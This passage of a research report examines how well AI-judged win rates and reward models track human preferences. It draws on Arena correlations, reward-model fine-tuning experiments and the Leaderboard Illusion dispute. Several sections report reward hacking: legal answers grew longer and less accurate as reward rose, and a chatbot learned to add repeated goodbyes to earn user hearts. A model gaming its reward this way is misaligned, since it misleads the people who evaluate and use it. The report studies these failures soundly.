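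The size of the gap between two judges' scores means little, because one judge may give higher scores overall. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. A widening gap is therefore better evidence, but not proof, because the second judge's errors may also change as the answers change.

Accuracy can start to fall early in training even as the reward rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the answers were 86 words longer and had more citations and legal jargon, which was also a sign of the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that searches for information. Its training score was around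 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length didn't help, because the fault was in the reward.

A gain is more believable when a different judge also finds it. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved a research agent's prompts using judges from one company, then had Claude Opus 4.8, from another company, score the results. On the same 12 tasks, the gain was 0.069 with the original judges and 0.129 with Claude. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the gain was larger with Claude, but nothing suggests that it depended on the original judges' preferences.

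If the measures diverge, the team can go back to the checkpoint where the independent measure peaked. Because the team has then used that measure to choose the checkpoint, it should report a win rate based on new prompts and judged by either a different judge model or people.

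## How closely judged rankings match human rankings

The best-known evidence for the length-controlled win rate is its Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Arena, up from 0.94 without length control. Dubois and colleagues knew of no automatic benchmark with a higher correlation. This is much weaker evidence than it seems that the win rate can reliably compare two checkpoints of one model.

### What the 0.98 covers

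The comparison used the 38 models that appeared on both leaderboards. Corrected win rates on AlpacaEval's leaderboard at the time ranged from about 2% to 50%. A judge can easily rank models from opposite ends of that range, and these easy pairs account for most of a rank correlation.

Spearman's formula can be used to calculate how far apart AlpacaEval and Arena typically rank a model. For 38 models, the root-mean-square difference is 3.8 positions at a correlation of 0.94, without length control, and 2.2 positions at 0.98, with it. Length control therefore removed a good part of the error, but an error of two positions is still enough to swap two similar checkpoints.

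The improvement is uncertain. Dubois and colleagues tested it with a bootstrap, which recalculates the correlations on many random resamples of the data, and got a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value for the advantage over MT-Bench, an older judged benchmark with 34 models in common with Arena, was 0.06. Agreement with Arena was also one of their criteria for choosing the regression over simpler corrections, which reached 0.96 (length-normalised) and 0.95 (length-balanced). Because they used the same human ranking to help choose the method and to evaluate it, the 0.98 is probably slightly optimistic.

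A small test with other judges shows why rankings of very different models are so stable. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order. But the gaps between models varied a lot by judge. Mistral Large led the June 2023 release of GPT-4 by 2.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 7.7 with Claude, and by 11.2 with Mistral Large judging itself. If the two models had been a few points closer, the choice of judge could have decided which came first.

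### Random errors and one-sided errors

Even the best judges disagree with people on about a third of individual answers. In a ranking of whole models, these errors largely cancel out if they are random, but not if they favour one model.

Suppose people prefer the second checkpoint's answers to the first's 55% of the time, and a judge reverses 30% of the human verdicts at random. The checkpoint keeps 70% of its wins and gains 30% of its losses, so its judged win rate is

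$$0.55 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.30 = 0.52$$

A judge that reverses a share $e$ of verdicts at random multiplies the expected win rate's distance from 50% by $1 - 2e$, so the win rate stays on the same side of 50% as long as $e$ is below one half. However, a smaller lead is harder to detect. If the lead shrinks from 5 points to 2, a team needs about six times as many prompts to detect it.

Now suppose the second checkpoint is really worse. People prefer its answers only 45% of the time, but they are longer, and the judge likes length. It turns 35% of the checkpoint's losses into wins and only 25% of its wins into losses:

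$$0.45 \times 0.75 + 0.55 \times 0.35 = 0.53$$

The judge now ranks the worse checkpoint higher. It agrees with people on 69.5% of single answers, and the judge with random errors agrees on 70%, so the team would not have spotted the wrong ranking from answer-level agreement.

With these error rates, the judge scores the wordier model as the overall winner whenever its true win rate is above 37.5%. If people preferred that model only 30% of the time, it would still lose, with a judged win rate of 47%. One-sided errors of this size therefore have little effect on the ranking of widely spaced models but can easily reverse two similar ones. As a result, a judge can have a correlation near 1 with Arena and still give the team the wrong order for two similar models.

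### The same votes, judged again

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) give real examples of both kinds of error in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They had language models and reward models choose between the answers in 16,038 pairs on which Arena visitors had already voted. The answers came from 20 models, so each judge's choices also produced a ranking of those models to compare with the human one. The third column of the table covers only pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer.

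| Judge or reward model | Agreement with voters | Agreement when the shorter answer won | Spearman correlation, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard's instructions | 67.7% | 52.7% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, AlpacaEval's instructions | 67.1% | 50.2% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval's instructions | 65.3% | 45.4% | 0.85 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 39.8% | 0.65 |
| Rule that favours the longer answer | 59.8% | 6.1% | 0.34 |
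| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 54.5% | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, Skywork's reward model agreed with voters less often than the length rule did, and only a little more often than chance. But it ranked the models about as well as GPT-4o did. It disagreed with the human ranking about which model was better in 15 of the 190 pairs, while the length rule disagreed in 67. Skywork's errors were mostly random, and each model appeared in about 1,600 comparisons, enough for such errors to cancel. The length rule's errors did not cancel because they all favoured the models that write most.

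Skywork's rankings get worse when there are fewer comparisons to average over, as they should if its errors are mostly random. On the 2,564 mathematics prompts, its correlation with voters' rankings fell to 0.76, while the correlation for GPT-4o using AlpacaEval's instructions stayed at 0.93. By contrast, the length rule agreed with voters 59.2% of the time on easy prompts, about the same as overall, but its ranking of models had almost no relation to theirs, with a correlation of 0.09.

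A judge can prefer longer answers and still rank models in the same order as people do. The published figures imply that GPT-4o, with AlpacaEval's instructions, picked the longer answer in about 67% of pairs, compared with roughly 60% for voters and 70% for Eurus. But GPT-4o was better than Eurus at recognising the answers that people liked, and the models were far enough apart that its preference for length didn't change their order. Eurus may have other biases that this comparison doesn't show.

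The judge's instructions also made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation was 0.97 with Arena-Hard's instructions, which have the judge write its own answer first, and 0.85 with AlpacaEval's, although its answer-level agreement was only 2 points higher with Arena-Hard's. A team that writes its own instructions for a well-tested judge can't assume that the published agreement still applies.

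Gao and colleagues also found that a judge's agreement with humans on individual answers is a poor guide to how well it ranks models. They ordered their judges by accuracy on AlpacaFarm's human labels, then by how closely each judge's ranking of models matched the ranking from those labels. The two orders differed substantially, even though both were based on the same answers and human judgements.

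### Closely matched models

Teams use these benchmarks to compare checkpoints, which Gao and colleagues name as an important use, and they need to know how often the judge is right when people have only a slight preference. To measure this, Gao and colleagues calculated the Kendall correlation with Arena only on pairs of models with close Arena scores. They left out pairs whose 95% confidence intervals overlapped, so that the human order was reasonably certain.

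Agreement with human rankings fell sharply for almost every judge as the models got closer. When GPT-4o judged answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, its correlation with the human ranking was 0.75 over all pairs. For pairs about 40 Arena points apart, the correlation was 0.25 lower, or about 0.5, which means that the judge ordered about three pairs in four correctly. A 40-point gap is roughly the difference between Qwen1.5-72B and an early release of GPT-4, and at that gap the stronger model should win about 56% of Arena votes.

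Random errors alone would probably not cause so many mistakes. If a judge reversed 30% of its verdicts at random, a true win rate of 56% would fall to about 52%, and with 805 prompts the wrong model would come out ahead in about one in ten such pairs. The remaining mistakes could come from errors that consistently favor one model, or from differences between AlpacaEval's prompts and those Arena users write.

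Agreement was also low in the baseline study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, which ranked 22 models on Arena-Hard 2.0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation with Arena averaged 0.48 across the 22 possible baselines and ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. A correlation of 0.48 means that the two rankings order about 60 of the 231 pairs of models differently.

The Kendall correlation of 0.48 isn't directly comparable with AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation of 0.98, because Kendall correlations usually come out lower. For typical data, a Kendall correlation of 0.48 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.67, and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 to a Kendall correlation of about 0.88, so the difference is large on either scale.

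Using a single baseline explains little of the disagreement with human rankings. When the judges compared every model with every other, the correlation with Arena was still only 0.33 to 0.51, depending on the judge. Some single baselines gave higher correlations than the full set of comparisons, but the best result out of 22 partly reflects luck. Too few prompts doesn't explain the disagreement either, because with DeepSeek-V3 judging every pair of models, the average correlation hardly changed between 50 prompts and 750. Random errors would have averaged out over the additional prompts, so most of the disagreement must be systematic.

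Some of that systematic disagreement may come from differences in prompts and scoring rather than from judge error. Arena-Hard 2.0's prompts are harder than most of the prompts Arena's visitors write. The human scores may also have been adjusted with Arena's style control, while the study describes no such adjustment to its judges' verdicts.

### Agreement on newer models

In 2025, AlpacaEval's agreement with Arena was well below the published 0.98. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several benchmarks with Arena's April 2025 style-controlled ranking of 23 models. One was IFEval, which gives a model instructions such as a word limit or a required format and uses a program, rather than an AI judge, to check whether the answer complies.

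The 23 models fall into two groups, with 16 between 10th and 74th place on Arena and seven between 92nd and 119th. The last column of the table gives the correlation for the 16 stronger models alone, calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Spearman correlation, all 23 models | 16 strongest models only |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.75 | 0.32 |
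| Arena-Hard | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| IFEval | 0.92 | 0.76 |

Leaving out the weakest models lowers any correlation, because it removes the pairs that are easiest to rank. Without them, AlpacaEval correlates only weakly with Arena. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest length-controlled win rate, 57.0%, but ranked 41st on Arena. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model ranked 74th, scored 44.9%, while Llama 3.1 405B, ranked 22nd, scored 39.2%. Arena-Hard matched Arena's ranking much better, as it did in Gao and colleagues' comparison of prompt sets.

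Length control didn't improve AlpacaEval's agreement with Arena this time, even though the Arena ranking had also been adjusted for length and formatting. Arena-Hard's style control lowered its correlation slightly, from 0.91 to 0.88. With 23 models, differences this small could be due to chance, but neither result suggests that a correction reliably brings a benchmark closer to human rankings. Liu and colleagues note that every judged benchmark they tested agreed with Arena less than its developers had reported at release, and suggest that the newer, stronger models are harder to rank.

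IFEval's high correlation should make a team cautious about what such figures prove. Its program doesn't check whether an answer is helpful, correct or well written, yet its ranking matched Arena's as closely as the ranking from Arena-Hard's judge did. Liu and colleagues' own benchmark, AlignEval, doesn't use the evaluated model's own answers at all. It has the model judge 2,671 pairs of other models' answers and scores it by how often its choices match a stronger model's. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the stronger model, AlignEval's correlation with Arena was 0.89, higher than AlpacaEval's.

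Both benchmarks can rank models well because models from different developers differ in general ability, and a more capable model tends to be better at obeying formats, judging answers and pleasing users. Fine-tuning can improve one of these skills without improving the others. A team could train a model to obey word limits and raise its IFEval score without making its answers any more useful, and Liu and colleagues warn that training a model as a judge could raise its AlignEval score in the same way. A judged win rate has the same weakness if fine-tuning teaches the model something that the judge rates highly and people don't. A correlation across dozens of unrelated models can't rule this out.

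### Arena as the standard

All these correlations use Arena's ranking as the standard, but that ranking may contain errors. Such errors may lower a correlation, or raise it if the judge makes the same mistakes as the voters.

Frick and colleagues used 16,038 votes from 6,120 people. About 55% of the prompts were in English, 11% in Chinese and 11% in Russian, and the rest were in more than 100 other languages. Roughly a third of the prompts counted as hard and 16% as mathematics. The researchers had removed conversations that contained personal information or that a moderation tool flagged as harmful, so the sample provides little evidence of how a model handles dangerous requests. A team building an assistant for tenants or hospital patients would have different users and questions, and even perfect agreement with Arena wouldn't show what those users prefer.

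Part of the agreement between judges and voters may come from favoring the same formatting and length. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, AlpacaEval's raw win rate had a correlation of 0.84 with Arena's unadjusted ranking and 0.76 with the style-controlled one, and Arena-Hard's correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.91. IFEval uses a scoring program that does not favor any style, and its correlation rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.92. These changes are small for 23 models, but they are consistent with a shared style preference.

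*The Leaderboard Illusion* makes a different criticism, that Arena's rules let some companies raise their positions without improving their models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. They analysed data on about 2 million votes and found that Arena let some developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

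Publishing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's strength for the same reason as choosing the best of twenty checkpoints. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The 95% intervals were about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. With intervals of that width, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average, equivalent to raising a 50% win rate to 53%. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, which had different strengths on other benchmarks, scored 1,097 and 1,059.

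How much developers gain in practice is less clear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different results for its simulation. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Gains that large require the versions to differ substantially in quality. If they do, much of the gain is real, because the developer has found and released a better model.

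The paper also criticizes how Arena distributed its data. It estimates that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the data from comparisons involving their models, while 83 open-weight models (whose developers publish the trained parameters but not everything needed to recreate them) together accounted for 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it. Removing models can make the remaining rankings less reliable, because the Bradley–Terry model needs enough comparisons to connect old models with new ones.

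Access to Arena data matters because developers can train on it. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena, so training on Arena data could raise a model in both rankings, although users with other kinds of requests might notice no difference.

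LMArena disputed several of these points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the claimed 100-point gain came from a plot with numbers unrelated to Arena. It also rejected the figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the leaderboard because it left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the correct share at 40.9%. The two sides are now close on this point, as the current version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives fully open-source models 8.9% of the data and open-weight models 29.7%, or 38.6% in total.

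According to The Decoder, Arena responded to criticism of private testing by saying that it tried to meet every developer's request within its capacity and that submitting several versions did not automatically bring an advantage. It also stressed that it published a score only for the version a developer released. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this doesn't answer the main objection. If a company releases whichever version scored highest, the published score is still the best of many, and nobody outside sees the others. Arena could reduce the problem by collecting new votes after the release and ranking the model on those alone.

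The dispute matters most for small differences between models. A bonus of 20 points won't move a weak model past a strong one, so it hardly affects a correlation across 38 models with widely spaced scores. It can easily reorder models with similar scores, as can Arena's ordinary sampling error. If the team entered both checkpoints on Arena and got intervals as wide as Cohere's, the scores would have to differ by about 30 points, equivalent to a 54% win rate, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

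## What people preferred after models were tuned on reward models

Agreement on a ranking of twenty unrelated models is indirect evidence of whether training against a reward model will improve a team's own model. In September 2024, Frick and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning one model against several reward models and having people vote on the results.

### Nine reward models, one starting model

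The experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained as an assistant. It used 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Arena's visitors and the rest from two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and MATH. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, with varying amounts of randomness so that the answers would differ.

Nine reward models then scored the same 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the researchers took a reward model's highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and an answer from a random position in that model's ranking as the rejected one. They used the same random positions for every reward model, so the nine training sets differed only because the reward models ranked the answers differently. They trained a copy of the starting model on each set with DPO.

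For six days, visitors to Arena compared the nine copies only with each other, the starting model, and two other Llama models. They cast 12,190 votes without knowing the models' names, and each model appeared in about 2,000 of those votes. The starting model scored 1178.

| Reward model used for training | Agreement with voters | Spearman correlation, 20 models | Arena score after tuning | Change: raw / style-controlled |
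|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 | +38 / +32 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 | +31 / +26 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 | +26 / +24 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 | +22 / +20 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 | +11 / +8 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 | −2 / −6 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 | −5 / −7 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 | −5 / −7 |
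| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 | −6 / −7 |

The 95% intervals extend about 10 points either way. Four tuned models were clearly better than the starting model. The 11-point gain from tuning on ArmoRM and the four small losses could be due to chance. The largest gain, 38 points, corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the starting model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is nearly nine times as large as the starting model, scored 1228, so training with the best reward model closed about three-quarters of the gap between them.

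Five of the nine reward models therefore produced no clear improvement, although the researchers had picked popular ones with high RewardBench scores. DPO pushed each copy of the model towards the answers its own reward model scored highest, so a team that checked only that reward model's scores would probably have seen all nine copies improve.

### Which measurements predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues compared the tuned models' Arena scores with dozens of measurements of the reward models. Answer-level agreement with Arena voters predicted the scores best. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, is 0.71 for the figures in the table.

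How well a reward model ranked the 20 existing models barely predicted how much people would like a model tuned on it. Skywork's Gemma-based reward model ranked them nearly as voters did, but the model trained on its choices finished slightly below the starting model. OffsetBias ranked them much less well, yet its tuned model gained 22 points. A likely reason is that random errors largely cancel out in a ranking but do harm in fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the reward model chooses among 16 answers that one model wrote to the same prompt, and every poor choice becomes a training example.

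The researchers also tested the reward models on questions with checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Reward models that more often preferred correct answers tended to produce better models after tuning, but this accuracy predicted the votes less well than agreement with people did. Mathematics was the most useful single subject for predicting the votes.

A reward model's scores in its weakest areas were a better guide to later votes than its average score. The researchers put its scores in six categories of prompts, such as coding and hard prompts, on a common scale. When they used a low score among the six instead of the middle or the top, the correlation between agreement and later votes rose to 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

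RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. The researchers had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a test usually predicts less within a group selected for high scores on it, so the result doesn't show that a low score is a good sign. Still, a team choosing among the leaderboard's top models in 2024 would have got no help from their ranking.

A reward model's resistance to length bias also did not guarantee that the model tuned on it would score well. Nemotron agreed with voters in 62.7% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer, more than any other judge or reward model in the study, but the model tuned on it had the lowest score of the nine. InternLM2-7B agreed in only 45.8% of those pairs, yet the model tuned on it gained 26 points and kept nearly all of that gain after style control.

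These correlations are very uncertain because they rest on only nine reward models. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Without the two Athene models, the correlation falls to 0.28, and four of the paper's authors had also worked on Athene. Since dozens of measurements were compared, the highest correlation is probably partly due to chance. The voters who supplied the test pairs also came from the same site as those who judged the tuned models, so agreement with their votes may predict other users' preferences less well.

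### How much of the gain was style

The style-controlled scores come close to measuring what the team wants to know, because they adjust human votes on fine-tuned models for length and markdown. The adjustment reduced the largest gain from 38 points to 32 and left the order of the models almost unchanged. Length and formatting therefore explain about a sixth of that gain, by the regression's estimate. In the judged comparison of TÜLU 2 before and after DPO, length explained between a third and a half of the gain.

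The comparison can't show that people are less swayed by length than judges are, because the two results came from different models, training data and corrections, and style control can remove too much or too little. But the result is evidence that preference training can produce gains that don't come mainly from longer or more heavily formatted answers.

Controlling for style slightly weakened the link between a reward model's agreement with voters and the score of the model tuned on it. The link between correctness and that score didn't change. Agreement with voters may partly measure whether the reward model gives higher scores to styles that voters like, which would then help the tuned model win votes from similar people.

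The main limitation is the training method. Frick and colleagues tuned the same starting model once per reward model, on answers written before training began. Training therefore could not lead the model to new kinds of answers that the reward model overrated, as PPO can. They warn that other starting models and methods may need different qualities in a reward model.

### Why accuracy is an incomplete guide

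Wen and colleagues started from the same simple case as Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with independent, normally distributed errors, and worked out how much of a gain in score is real at each level of accuracy. If $A$ is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, their equations simplify to

$$\text{share of a score gain that is real} = \sin^2\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

| Accuracy | Real share of the gain |
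|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% |

Here accuracy means agreement with true quality, so it isn't comparable with the 60–67% agreement with individual voters, who often disagree with each other.

Contrary to the formula, equally accurate reward models often weren't equally good training targets in the experiments. Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but not whether optimisation will steer the model being tuned towards those mistakes.

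The most useful test pairs also depended on the method. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when the test set paired middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, pairs of very good and middling answers worked better, probably because PPO changes the model more, so the reward model later has to distinguish mostly between good answers. Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two improved the predictions a little, raising the Spearman correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. Rewording the test prompts weakened the correlation for PPO.

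A reward model can also be accurate and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reinforcement-learning methods that use the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a model usually writes one of two answers to a prompt. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 may have the order right, but it gives the model little reason to change. One that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 pushes much harder. The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, the spread of scores over the answers $y$ that the current model $\pi$ writes to a prompt $x$:

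$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The training time needed for a given improvement provably grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power of −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Because the variance depends on which answers the model tends to write, a reward model can work well for one starting model and badly for another.

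In their first experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against six reward models with scores on a common scale. One ordered every pair correctly but gave answers very similar scores, and true quality rose more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the data, the gain in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. With longer training, gains from the less accurate reward models levelled off sooner, and quality could start to fall.

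In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several starting models against four public reward models. Which reward model improved quality the most depended on the starting model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it did not produce the largest gain in quality because it was inaccurate. A team choosing between training runs by reward gain could easily have picked the wrong one.

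Reward variance can't explain why some reward models failed in the Arena experiment, because its training sets used only the order of the scores. In the later experiments, Wen and colleagues and Razin and colleagues each measured "true quality" with another reward model rather than human judgments. In their main experiments, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, which agreed with Arena voters only 60.6% of the time and produced no clear gain when used for training.

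### RewardBench 2 and the choice of training method

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, predicts best-of-n results well but is much less useful for PPO. It tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and precise instructions. On most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts were unpublished requests from real users, which reward models are less likely to have trained on.

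In the best-of-n test, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven automatic benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues then used PPO with 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine automatic benchmarks. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the model and its training prompts.

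| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on a Tülu model, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on a Tülu model, with different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |

A very low RewardBench 2 score was a useful sign of a poor result. Among the other 14 reward models, however, higher scores went with worse results (correlation −0.72). The highest-scoring reward model raised the average by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 23 points lower raised it by 6.1.

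Malik and colleagues attribute this to how the reward model was built. If it started from a different base than the model it trains, or was trained on different prompts, it may misjudge that model's new answers. They advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model, rather than downloading the highest scorer.

Shared ancestry between the reward model and the model being tuned doesn't explain the Arena results. One of the Skywork reward models was built on Llama 3.1 8B, as was the model tuned with it, but it produced no gain. InternLM2-7B, which comes from a different family, produced the third-largest gain. DPO may be less sensitive to ancestry because the reward model only has to score answers from the starting model, not new ones generated as training changes the model.

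The PPO experiment also casts doubt on agreement with Arena voters as a general predictor. Malik and colleagues scored their reward models on the pairs that Frick and colleagues had collected. One that agreed with voters 63.2% of the time produced the smallest gain of the 14, while one that agreed 59.5% of the time produced a gain of 6.1 points. But these gains were measured on automatic benchmarks, many of which test knowledge and reasoning, and a model could improve on those without winning more votes.

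### Reactions from people using the product

Two studies from Meta have much larger human samples, although neither asked people which of two answers was better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart, which happens about once in a thousand answers. They averaged the reward model's scores over the same 10,000 prompts for each of 10 versions of the chatbot's model, none trained directly to earn hearts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when users tried each version.

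This is encouraging evidence for using mean reward to measure related checkpoints. But the reward model had learned from the same kind of users, on the same product, as those whose reactions it predicted, an advantage that a team using a public reward model doesn't have.

Han and colleagues next trained models using the reward model together with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They compared two versions tuned this way with a third trained only on helpfulness and safety, randomly assigning each user to one version.

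| | Small weight on hearts | Large weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness reward score | −4% | −16% |
| Change in answer length | +1% | −2% |
| Answers containing "bye" (0.72% without the target) | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Real users responded as the reward model predicted, and longer answers can't explain the result. But the version with the larger weight learned to increase its reward by saying goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason, because people often leave a heart when they end a friendly conversation. It also produced about half as many follow-up questions. A length-controlled score would not have detected either change, because the answers had not become longer.

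The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long randomised tests, with gains of up to 19.4% in engagement depth. The team removed training pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to rely on those features.

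The tests support the whole development process rather than the reward model alone, because each generation also changed the training data and combined several kinds of training. Engagement is a doubtful measure of instruction following, since people may keep talking to a character that ignores their requests. Nie and colleagues measured instruction following separately, and it rose from 59.2% to 84.8%.

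### Human tests of a checkpoint before and after training

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contains the comparison closest to the team's own. People and AI judges compared a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which.

| Majority verdict | Tuned model wins | Tie | Tuned model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
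| People | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

The tuned model's share of wins is almost 13 points lower with people than with the judges, mostly because people declared more ties. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 75% with the judges and 71% with people. The paper treats the test as a rough check because it was small and the annotators weren't experts. People and judges could also have favoured the same superficial feature, so their agreement doesn't show that the answers were more useful.

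Small samples are a common problem in such tests. For *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), two people judged 100 replies from each model, including models trained against an AI judge. With 100 yes-or-no verdicts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too large to detect the gains that fine-tuning often produces.

There is very little direct human evidence on length-controlled gains from fine-tuning. A full test would compare the change in length-controlled win rate after training with length-adjusted human votes on the same two checkpoints. The Arena experiment provides adjusted human votes for nine tuned versions of one small model from 2024. Hu and colleagues had people compare answers of similar length, but the answers differed because of prompt instructions, not training. The eight students in the ODIN study compared fine-tuned models at similar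 lengths, but they compared two training methods, not a model with its earlier checkpoint. None of these studies establishes how many points a length-controlled win rate must rise before people prefer the new model.

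## Checking a gain against human labels

The team can test its second checkpoint's gain in steps, starting with the least expensive. Automatic checks rule out particular explanations for a higher win rate, such as response length or one judge's preferences. A small human sample then tests whether people also prefer the second checkpoint's responses. The team should choose the prompts, judges and sample size before it sees any results, because trying several analyses and reporting the most favorable exaggerates the gain, just as reporting the best of twenty checkpoints does.

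### Length beside both win rates

The team should report the mean answer length, raw win rate and length-controlled win rate for each checkpoint. Readers need all three because they can't calculate the length-controlled rate from the other two. On the leaderboard that Dubois and colleagues published, Claude 3 Sonnet and a system called Samba-CoE had similar raw win rates (25.6% and 27.0%) and similar average lengths (1,420 and 1,578 characters). Controlling for length raised Claude's win rate by 9.3 points and Samba-CoE's by 4.5, which reversed their order.

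### An unrelated judge

The next step is to repeat the comparison with a judge from a different company, one that had no part in producing the training data. If the gain disappears, it probably depended on the first judge's preferences.

The team should report each judge's result separately instead of pooling the verdicts. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model so that judges can differ in how sharply they tell models apart:

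$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

A judge with a $\gamma_k$ near zero is practically guessing. In simulations with judges of varying reliability, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model treated all verdicts as equally informative, and its 95% intervals contained the true strength less than 95% of the time. More comparisons lowered that share further, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate.

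Estimating $\gamma_k$ doesn't correct for shared bias. As Xu and colleagues point out, $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly a judge's verdicts follow the ranking inferred from all the judges, not whether that ranking is correct. If every judge rates long answers higher, the judge that does so most consistently could get the most weight. Agreement between two judges is therefore useful evidence, but it can't replace human labels.

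### Concise and detailed prompts

The team can also rerun both checkpoints with each of the two instructions Dubois and colleagues used to test their correction: "Answer with as much detail as possible" and "Be as concise as possible while still providing all the necessary information". With the normal answers, this gives six sets of answers, three from each checkpoint.

The most useful comparison is between the second checkpoint's normal answers and the first checkpoint's detailed ones, because their lengths may be similar. The results might look like this:

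| Second checkpoint | First checkpoint | Mean words, second / first | Second checkpoint's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 280 / 200 | 58% |
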